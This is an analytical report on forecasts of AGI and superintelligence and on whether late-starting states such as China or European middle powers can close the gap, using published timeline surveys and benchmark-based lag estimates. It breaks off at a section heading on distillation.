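# Timelines to superintelligence and whether a late-starting state can compete in AI development

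## The argument that short timelines shut out late starters

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. As of December 2026, nobody has announced such a system, though several companies say they aim to build one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. Forecasters often give a date for AGI but not for superintelligence, and definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving "AGI" for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

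A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, ideally with a probability for each year. Short timelines generally mean a few years. Some analysts conclude from short timelines that a late starter, meaning a state that begins a serious effort to build the most advanced AI after the leader did, will run out of time to close the gap. If they are right, a British or Indian programme to build such AI would probably be wasted money, and China's prospects would depend on a matter of months.

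### Who is where in December 2026

American companies make the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a score called the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on the index at the end of November with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between.

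Points on an index are a poor measure of time, so analysts also estimate the lag, meaning how long ago the leader's best model was as capable as the follower's best model is now. For China, recent estimates run from about three to nine months. Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is "always months behind" on general capability benchmarks. China's position also rests on more than one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

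China is a close follower, meaning a late starter whose developers already train models near the frontier. The other late starters, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, are outsiders, meaning they have no developer near the frontier. The United Kingdom is also an outsider, because London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

How fast a follower can move depends largely on compute and diffusion. Compute is the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Analysts measure it in gigawatts of electrical power or in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's supply through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to named countries. Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from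 leader to follower through publication, hiring, imitation, theft or distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Because of diffusion, the lag can differ from the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to match a level the leader has already reached. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on agreements to slow AI, measures catch-up time as how many months the leader could halt completely and still be ahead. A follower with a six-month lag might need a year to reach the leader's present level if it is short of chips, or two months if it can copy the methods.

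### Three premises

Advocates of the argument seldom lay it out in steps, but it has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. Closing the gap with the leader takes longer than the time left.
3. Closing the gap afterwards is impossible or worthless.

If superintelligence is twenty years away, an outsider that needs ten years to assemble chips, power and researchers has time to spare, which removes most of the reason to believe the second premise. Even if it is only three years away, a follower that can reach the frontier in one year still has time to catch up. And a state that gets superintelligence two years late has not been shut out if it can still use it much as the leader does, though it has lost two years of benefits.

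The premises are also connected. Many people expect superintelligence soon because they expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. The same process is the main reason to think that a lead could become permanent. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage "can only grow". So evidence for an early date will often also be evidence for a lasting lead. But if superintelligence comes soon because the remaining steps turn out to be easy, followers should find them easy too, and the lead may not last.

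For China, the difficulty is mostly in the third premise. Its lag of some months is shorter than the time left on all but the very shortest timelines. But if both countries advance at the same speed, China will still be months behind when superintelligence arrives, so the question is whether arriving months later is good enough. For outsiders, the first question is whether they could get near the frontier at all.

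"Compete" can mean several things here. One is building the best model in the world. For that goal, the argument depends almost entirely on its first two premises, since a state that cannot close the gap in time will not be first. Another is staying close behind the best, as China does now, which is worthwhile only if second place has some value.

Competing can also mean gaining from AI that others build. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend this to the "middle powers", advanced economies without frontier developers. They think such states can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The research organisation Forethought reaches a similar view, though it assumes that superintelligence will by default leave middle powers far behind. In its 2026 plan for these states, it says that catching up with American developers "seems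 very hard", but suggests that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep them economically relevant. This is because AI creates value only in combination with factories, expert know-how and supplier relationships, most of which are outside the United States.

The obvious weakness is that someone else controls access to the models. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, points out that Washington and Beijing have not settled what winning would mean. A government that wants military superiority has reason to withhold its best models, while one that wants market share has reason to sell them. Short timelines exclude outsiders from this third kind of competition only if the leader refuses to sell or uses its lead to dominate them anyway.

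### Where the argument comes from

The third premise is the oldest. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* around the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one "sufficient for complete world domination" (as reported in Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

Bostrom compares the gap between the front-runner and the next project with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In historical technology races, the gap was typically a few months to a few years, while the takeoff could take days, months or decades. A front-runner with a one-year lead would go through a week-long takeoff alone, but if the takeoff lasted thirty years, several projects would go through it side by side.

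Even an overlap may not keep the runner-up competitive, because progress speeds up during a takeoff. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable while capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable once it doubles every month.

Bostrom was writing about projects rather than states, and his reasoning does not depend on takeoff happening soon, because a fast takeoff in 2090 would favour the front-runner just as much.

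Critics replied the same year. The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everybody else combined. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and that whatever speeds up research inside the project should speed it up outside too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, estimated in a guest section of Grace's post that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

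That objection is somewhat weaker now because the leaders are no longer small. At a budget of 100 billion dollars, the same arithmetic requires a hundredfold rise. The AI news site Transformer notes in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) that American companies together now spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Hanson's point about diffusion still holds because it does not depend on the size of the project.

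After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular together in American policy circles: that AGI was imminent ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoffs"), and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance ("decisive strategic advantage"). The strategy that followed was to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Officials who pursued it were in effect trying to make the argument apply to China, by making its catch-up time longer than the time left before AGI.

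Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which estimated that AGI would arrive around 2027. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal twenty or thirty years of progress, roughly the technological lead that Aschenbrenner says the American-led coalition had when it routed Iraq's army in 1991. *Situational Awareness* argues that if takeoff is fast enough, "mere months" might be decisive, and a country months behind on AGI could be "permanently left behind".

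Aschenbrenner extends this even to nuclear deterrence, arguing that superintelligence could locate submarines and build near-perfect missile defences. The Gulf War is not evidence for this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to undermine deterrence and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

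Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a "pretty clear path" for China to compete by building more power and data centres than the United States and stealing the key algorithms or the finished models. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. The argument's most famous advocate therefore accepts its first and third premises but rejects the second for China, the one state that is close behind. The essay treats other democracies mainly as allies of the United States.

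### AI as an ordinary technology

The opposing view is that a country loses little by coming second. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives electricity, cars and computers as examples. The pioneers got rich and a few towns became industrial centres, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies.

Alexander contrasts the atomic bomb, which a country either has or lacks, with the stealth bomber, since a country that is behind on stealth bombers just has slightly worse aircraft. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, so a state two years behind would have slightly worse AI. The one exception Alexander allows is a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself past some threshold. In 2023 Alexander doubted this would happen, partly because compute is so often the limit.

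The historical comparison seems stronger for close followers than for outsiders. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a decisive lead is possible even in a slow takeoff. He notes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power massively in a few leading nations. There were always several of these nations, and they kept each other in check, so none dominated. Countries in second or third place did well, but those far behind often did not, even though electricity eventually reached them.

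Alexander's exception also looks more likely than it did. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues describe this as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. Alexander came to take the possibility seriously. *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025) considers a transition to superintelligence within about a year, driven by better algorithms rather than more compute, in which the first nation to get there gains a decisive advantage. But sceptics point out that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would give followers time.

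*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, which shows that some of the premises can be accepted without the others. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence soon and a decisive advantage for whoever builds it first. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work while states and economies carry on in recognisable form. Many of them also expect slow progress, but some do not, so it is possible to accept the first premise and deny the third. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" also expect superintelligence soon, but they deny that anyone will control it. If they are correct, late starters are still shut out, but the states ahead of them do not win either.

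### What evidence could settle it

Forecasts bear directly on the first premise if they cover superintelligence or estimate how long after AGI it would arrive. Assessing the second premise requires both those forecasts and estimates of catch-up time, because it compares the two. For China, measured lags between models help estimate catch-up time. For outsiders, the estimates depend more on how long it takes to build chip factories, power supplies and data centres, and on how earlier latecomers fared.

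The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet observed a lead in superintelligence. The evidence consists of growth models, game theory, war games and historical analogy, and it depends heavily on assumptions. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND model of two competing economies, Tobias Sytsma finds that early leads erode under some assumptions and compound under others. A lead can compound without recursive self-improvement, because profits from AI can pay for more hardware. The third premise could therefore hold even if takeoff is slow.

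Government behavior is harder to use as evidence, because it can also change whether late starters are able to compete. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, its current lag may overstate how long it would need to catch up if it tried. A leader that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage also has a reason to keep its best models from everyone else, and that decision would shut outsiders out even if the belief was wrong.

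## What forecasters expect: arrival dates and catch-up times

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. There are far fewer forecasts of when a late starter will catch up, and the best known come from three Chinese researchers who spoke at the same conference in January 2026.

### Arrival dates at the end of 2026

AI company leaders give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He would test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

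Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In December 2025 he gave this a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Full AGI would then probably come in the early 2030s, somewhat later than Hassabis expects.

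The nonprofit AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, last updated its forecasts in August 2026. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. After that comes AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's forecasts separately. Brendan Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Kokotajlo expects faster progress. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, his median forecast for expert-level AI is November 2028, meaning he thinks it as likely as not to arrive by then. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible,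 so they will be too early if governments or companies slow it down.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, are later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives the site's February figures as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Metaculus uses a demanding definition of AGI that includes general robotics, which probably explains some of the difference.

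The newest large expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives much later dates still. Its questions, answered in April and May, concerned a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

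In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". They reviewed other people's forecasts and trends in compute, data and algorithms, but stopped collecting material in November 2025, just before many forecasters shortened their timelines.

Forecasts for superintelligence itself vary just as widely. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes an AI industry divided between people who think it might arrive in 2028 and people who think it is 15, 20 or 25 years away.

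### Definitions and interests

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Wesney (2026) points out in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* that the median date moves by some seventy years when the survey question is about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that AGI is already here, a claim Legg called premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

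But people who agree on the definition can still disagree about the date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares Hassabis's strict definition of AGI, but predicts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that it will not arrive this decade.

Many forecasters also have something to gain. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away. Semafor reported that the same essay called for chip export controls against China, a policy easier to justify if the date is close. But company leaders see new models before anyone else, and Negele and colleagues note that these leaders were comparatively accurate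 about past jumps in capability.

At least one company's forecast date is close. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical at the time.

### How the dates moved from 2022 to 2026

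In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast put arrival about fifty years away. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 still gave late dates. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI found a median in the mid-2040s for forecasts based on judgement and in the 2080s for those based on explicit models. Large language models then improved faster than most people had expected, and by late 2024 the Metaculus median was 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates, though none seemed especially reliable.

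In 2025 many forecasters reversed course and predicted later dates. AI agents were too unreliable for most work, and OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed the public even though its capabilities were in line with the existing trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. In December, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their model for the scenario *AI 2027* had. They had come to expect AI to help less with AI research before coding was fully automated.

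Within weeks the forecasts changed direction again. Programmers found that new coding agents, starting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could finish substantial projects on their own. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Wiblin, that length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) accordingly moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved them slightly earlier.

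Hassabis's forecast moved further in the same year, from five to ten years in January to around 2030 in May. In between, he said on a podcast that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and that this was in line with Legg's 2010 prediction, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 dates from 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a 2023 Chinese news report.

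Metaculus's median forecast hardly moved in 2026. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, it was February 2033 on 4 September, about the same as in February 2026 and two years later than at the end of 2024. So the change in 2026 was large among people who follow AI closely, but not universal. Wiblin's own timeline shortened by about one year.

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Lifland and colleagues estimate that reality is moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The expert panel has been too slow. This spring its median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. In the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a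 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median of 2050, but I don't think it is decisive.

 

A forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to arrive late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster benchmark gains. But it describes other forecasters, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is.

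### When China could draw level

At the January conference, the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. But Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist for AI at Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports all three views.

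Lin and Yao may disagree less than it seems, because overtaking the leader is harder than drawing level. They also had similar concerns. Speakers at the summit said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and Yao called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle. Tang gave his warning even though he had a commercial reason to sound confident, since Zhipu had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock market.

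No leading Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable forecast since. Most newer estimates concern the lag, which Lifland and colleagues estimated in August at about seven months.

Closing a seven-month gap would take three to five years because the leader keeps advancing. If the leader moves at a steady speed, a follower seven months behind has to progress about 19% faster than the leader to catch up in three years, or about 12% faster to catch up in five.

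If China takes three to five years from January 2026 to catch up, it would draw level between 2029 and 2031. That is around or slightly after the time Hassabis expects AGI, and at least two years before the Metaculus median date for it.

### The odds of finishing in time

Suppose an outsider starts a programme in January 2027 and needs three, five or eight years to reach the frontier. Its chance of getting there before AGI is the probability that AGI arrives after January 2030, 2032 or 2035, respectively.

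The table uses two forecasts invented for illustration. They are identical up to 2030 and share a median at the end of that year. They differ only in how much probability they assign to late dates.

| Year | Short tail: arrives this year | Short tail: arrives later | Long tail: arrives this year | Long tail: arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 2028 | 10% | 85% | 10% | 85% |
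| 2029 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| 2030 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2031 | 20% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| 2032 | 13% | 17% | 4% | 41% |
| 2033 | 8% | 9% | 3% | 38% |
| 2034 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 35% |

A three-year programme finishes at the end of 2029 and has a 70% chance of being ready first under either forecast. The chance falls to 30% with the short tail and 45% with the long one for a five-year programme, and to 4% and 35% respectively for an eight-year programme. A government can therefore infer little about a long programme's prospects from the median date alone.

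Published forecasts differ just as widely. On Halstead's figures, a three-year programme has a 40% chance of finishing before the Automated Coder arrives, and an eight-year programme has a 20% chance. Their odds of finishing before AGI would be better, since AGI should come later. On the Metaculus figures, a three-year programme has about a 75% chance of finishing before AGI. A five-year programme has about a 60% chance if the probability is spread evenly between the published dates. An eight-year programme has a somewhat less than 50% chance, and how much less depends on the tail of the forecast. jdinkla (2026) lists a combined forecast from several platforms with an 80% interval of 2027 to 2043, so forecasters still take a date in the early 2040s seriously. On the expert panel's figures, even an eight-year programme has a better than 80% chance of finishing in time.

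If a five-year programme has a 50% chance of taking eight years instead, its odds of finishing before AGI fall from 30% to 17% with the short tail, and from 45% to 40% with the long one. But the relevant deadline may be superintelligence rather than AGI. If superintelligence comes two years after AGI, an eight-year programme has the odds given in the table for 2032, 17% with the short tail and 41% with the long one. Whether such odds justify the expense also depends on what finishing in time is worth and on what rivals do.

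What could make AGI arrive late? Wiblin gives four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many skills besides coding AI needs before it can improve itself without human help.
- Current methods may not be able to teach some crucial abilities, such as learning from few examples or having original insights.
- Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, may not help much with messier work.
- Automating AI research may not speed it up much if researchers are short of compute for experiments.

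Wiblin also expects progress to slow after about 2030 if nothing new turns up. AI companies now get more chips partly by taking production capacity from phones, games and other computers, and by then much less will be left to take.

### Why the two dates are linked

The calculation above treats the arrival date and the length of the programme as independent, but whatever slows the frontier will often help followers. If the leaders need a new idea to make progress, followers can master the existing ones in the meantime, and may be able to copy the new idea once somebody has it. Recursive self-improvement would instead bring AGI sooner and make the leaders harder to catch.

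A programme's chance of being ready before AGI arrives can depend on whether its completion time is correlated with AGI's arrival time. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or six, and the programme is equally likely to take four years or eight. If the two times are independent, the programme has a 25% chance of being ready first, since that requires it to take four years and AGI to take six. If the programme always takes four years when AGI takes six, the chance doubles to 50%.

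The link does not always improve the odds. Suppose instead that AGI takes three or ten years and the programme takes two or six. The programme then has a 75% chance if the dates are independent, but only 50% if it is always fast when AGI is slow. The chance falls because the programme now always takes six years when AGI takes three, and takes two only when six would have been soon enough.

Some causes of delay would also hold followers back. A worldwide chip shortage would slow the leaders but make chips more expensive for everyone. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026. A state just starting to buy chips may suffer more from a shortage than a company that already has them.

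A deliberate slowdown could have a larger effect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 through an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would have companies in several countries scale up slowly instead of racing. A programme that started in 2027 would then have thirteen years before superintelligence, although a state that joined the deal might have to accept limits on its own development. The project's arrival forecasts exclude this scenario because they assume that nobody slows AI down.

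## Measured gaps between leading and following models

Estimates that China is about seven months behind come from test scores, which analysts have to convert into time.

### How a score becomes a lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the last day on which the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model released so far. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

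For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. So China was five months behind on 20 April. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have grown to seven months by 18 June. The measured lag therefore depends partly on how recently a Chinese developer released a better model.

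Another method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores almost 8 points higher, which is between six and seven months of progress at that rate. The two methods give different answers because American scores rise in jumps rather than steadily.

Neither answer is exact, because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the same speed. All recent models probably share some of that error, so the gap between two of them should be less uncertain than either score.

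### China's lag since 2023

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

Newer figures mostly concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months in October 2025. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. By November, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put China's lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's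 Hardware reports that Epoch compared Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and put the gap at six to seven months.

The lag fell sharply in 2024 and has since gone up and down without a clear trend. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have changed this. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that the model's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

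A steady lag still means that China has kept pace with a leader that is speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. It now rises about 8 points in seven months, compared with a little over 4 before the acceleration.

### Tests that give other answers

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

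*p* = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, about the same as GPT-5, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only about two months. Its results and CAISI's can both be accurate because they come from different tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so close to the maximum that these tests can't show much of a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software tools into other programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's selection of tests seems more reliable, because it fixed the list before seeing the results and developers cannot tune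 a model for a test they have never seen.

Both American and Chinese developers tend to report higher scores for their models than independent tests find. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independently verified ones. The developers' scores were about five percentage points higher on average, and the difference in this gap between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant.

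Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% by early autumn, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. When leading models already score above 80 out of 100, a 3% gap is compatible with a six-month lag.

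Rankings have a different weakness, because a model can fall without getting worse. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. The 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models at the end of November is not comparable with July's scores, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between and Chinese models do slightly worse on the tests it added.

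The gap also varies greatly by subject. Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. But The Decoder reported that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models solve close to 90%.

In cybersecurity, too, Kimi K3 was far behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a separate test, models had to exploit flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The assessment does not give the lag in months, but a government that cares mainly about cyberattacks should still give these results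 more weight than the average across all subjects.

### Europe, South Korea and the Gulf

Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral AI, scored 134.9 on the ECI when it came out in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level in September 2024, so the French model was about eight months behind. The best Chinese models at the time scored about 139.

An eight-month lag is surprisingly short for an outsider, but the estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for Mistral's score runs from 125 to 136. A score of 125 would be slightly below GPT-4's original level, which would mean a lag of more than two years.

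The Gulf's best-known early model, Falcon-40B from the United Arab Emirates, scored 102 on the ECI in 2023, 24 points below GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored about 117 in November 2022, before the ECI data begin, so Falcon lagged by at least six months, but the exact gap is unknown.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models to score above 50 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). The highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, made by the American company Nvidia, scored 38, so those from Europe, South Korea and the Gulf must have scored no more than that. This limit does not apply to closed models, such as Mistral Medium 3.

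### Catching up without overtaking

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

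Among the 12 developers with enough releases, a 10-point larger gap to the best rival in a category was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next model. This estimate adjusts for each developer's usual progress in that category and for general progress in each quarter. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 2.5 to 7 points. The pattern was strongest among weaker models.

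Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

These results do not imply that followers will overtake leaders, because a follower can narrow the gap with every release and still be behind. If the leader stands still, a follower that closes 48% of the gap with each release goes from 100 points behind to 52, then 27, then 14. If the leader gains 20 points between the follower's releases, the gap settles at about 42 points, because 48% of 42 is 20. This example is simplified, since the study measures improvement on top of the progress that all developers share.

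Raman and colleagues also prove that gaps shrink to zero under certain conditions. One condition is diminishing returns, meaning that each further investment adds less capability than the last. Recursive self-improvement could break this condition, because a leader's better models would make its next investment more productive.

The study does not separate American from Chinese developers, so some of the crowding may come from American companies catching up with each other. Votes are also a poor measure of performance on tasks that voters cannot judge. In July, Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, as Axios reported, despite Kimi K3's weak results in advanced mathematics.

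### How much distillation helps

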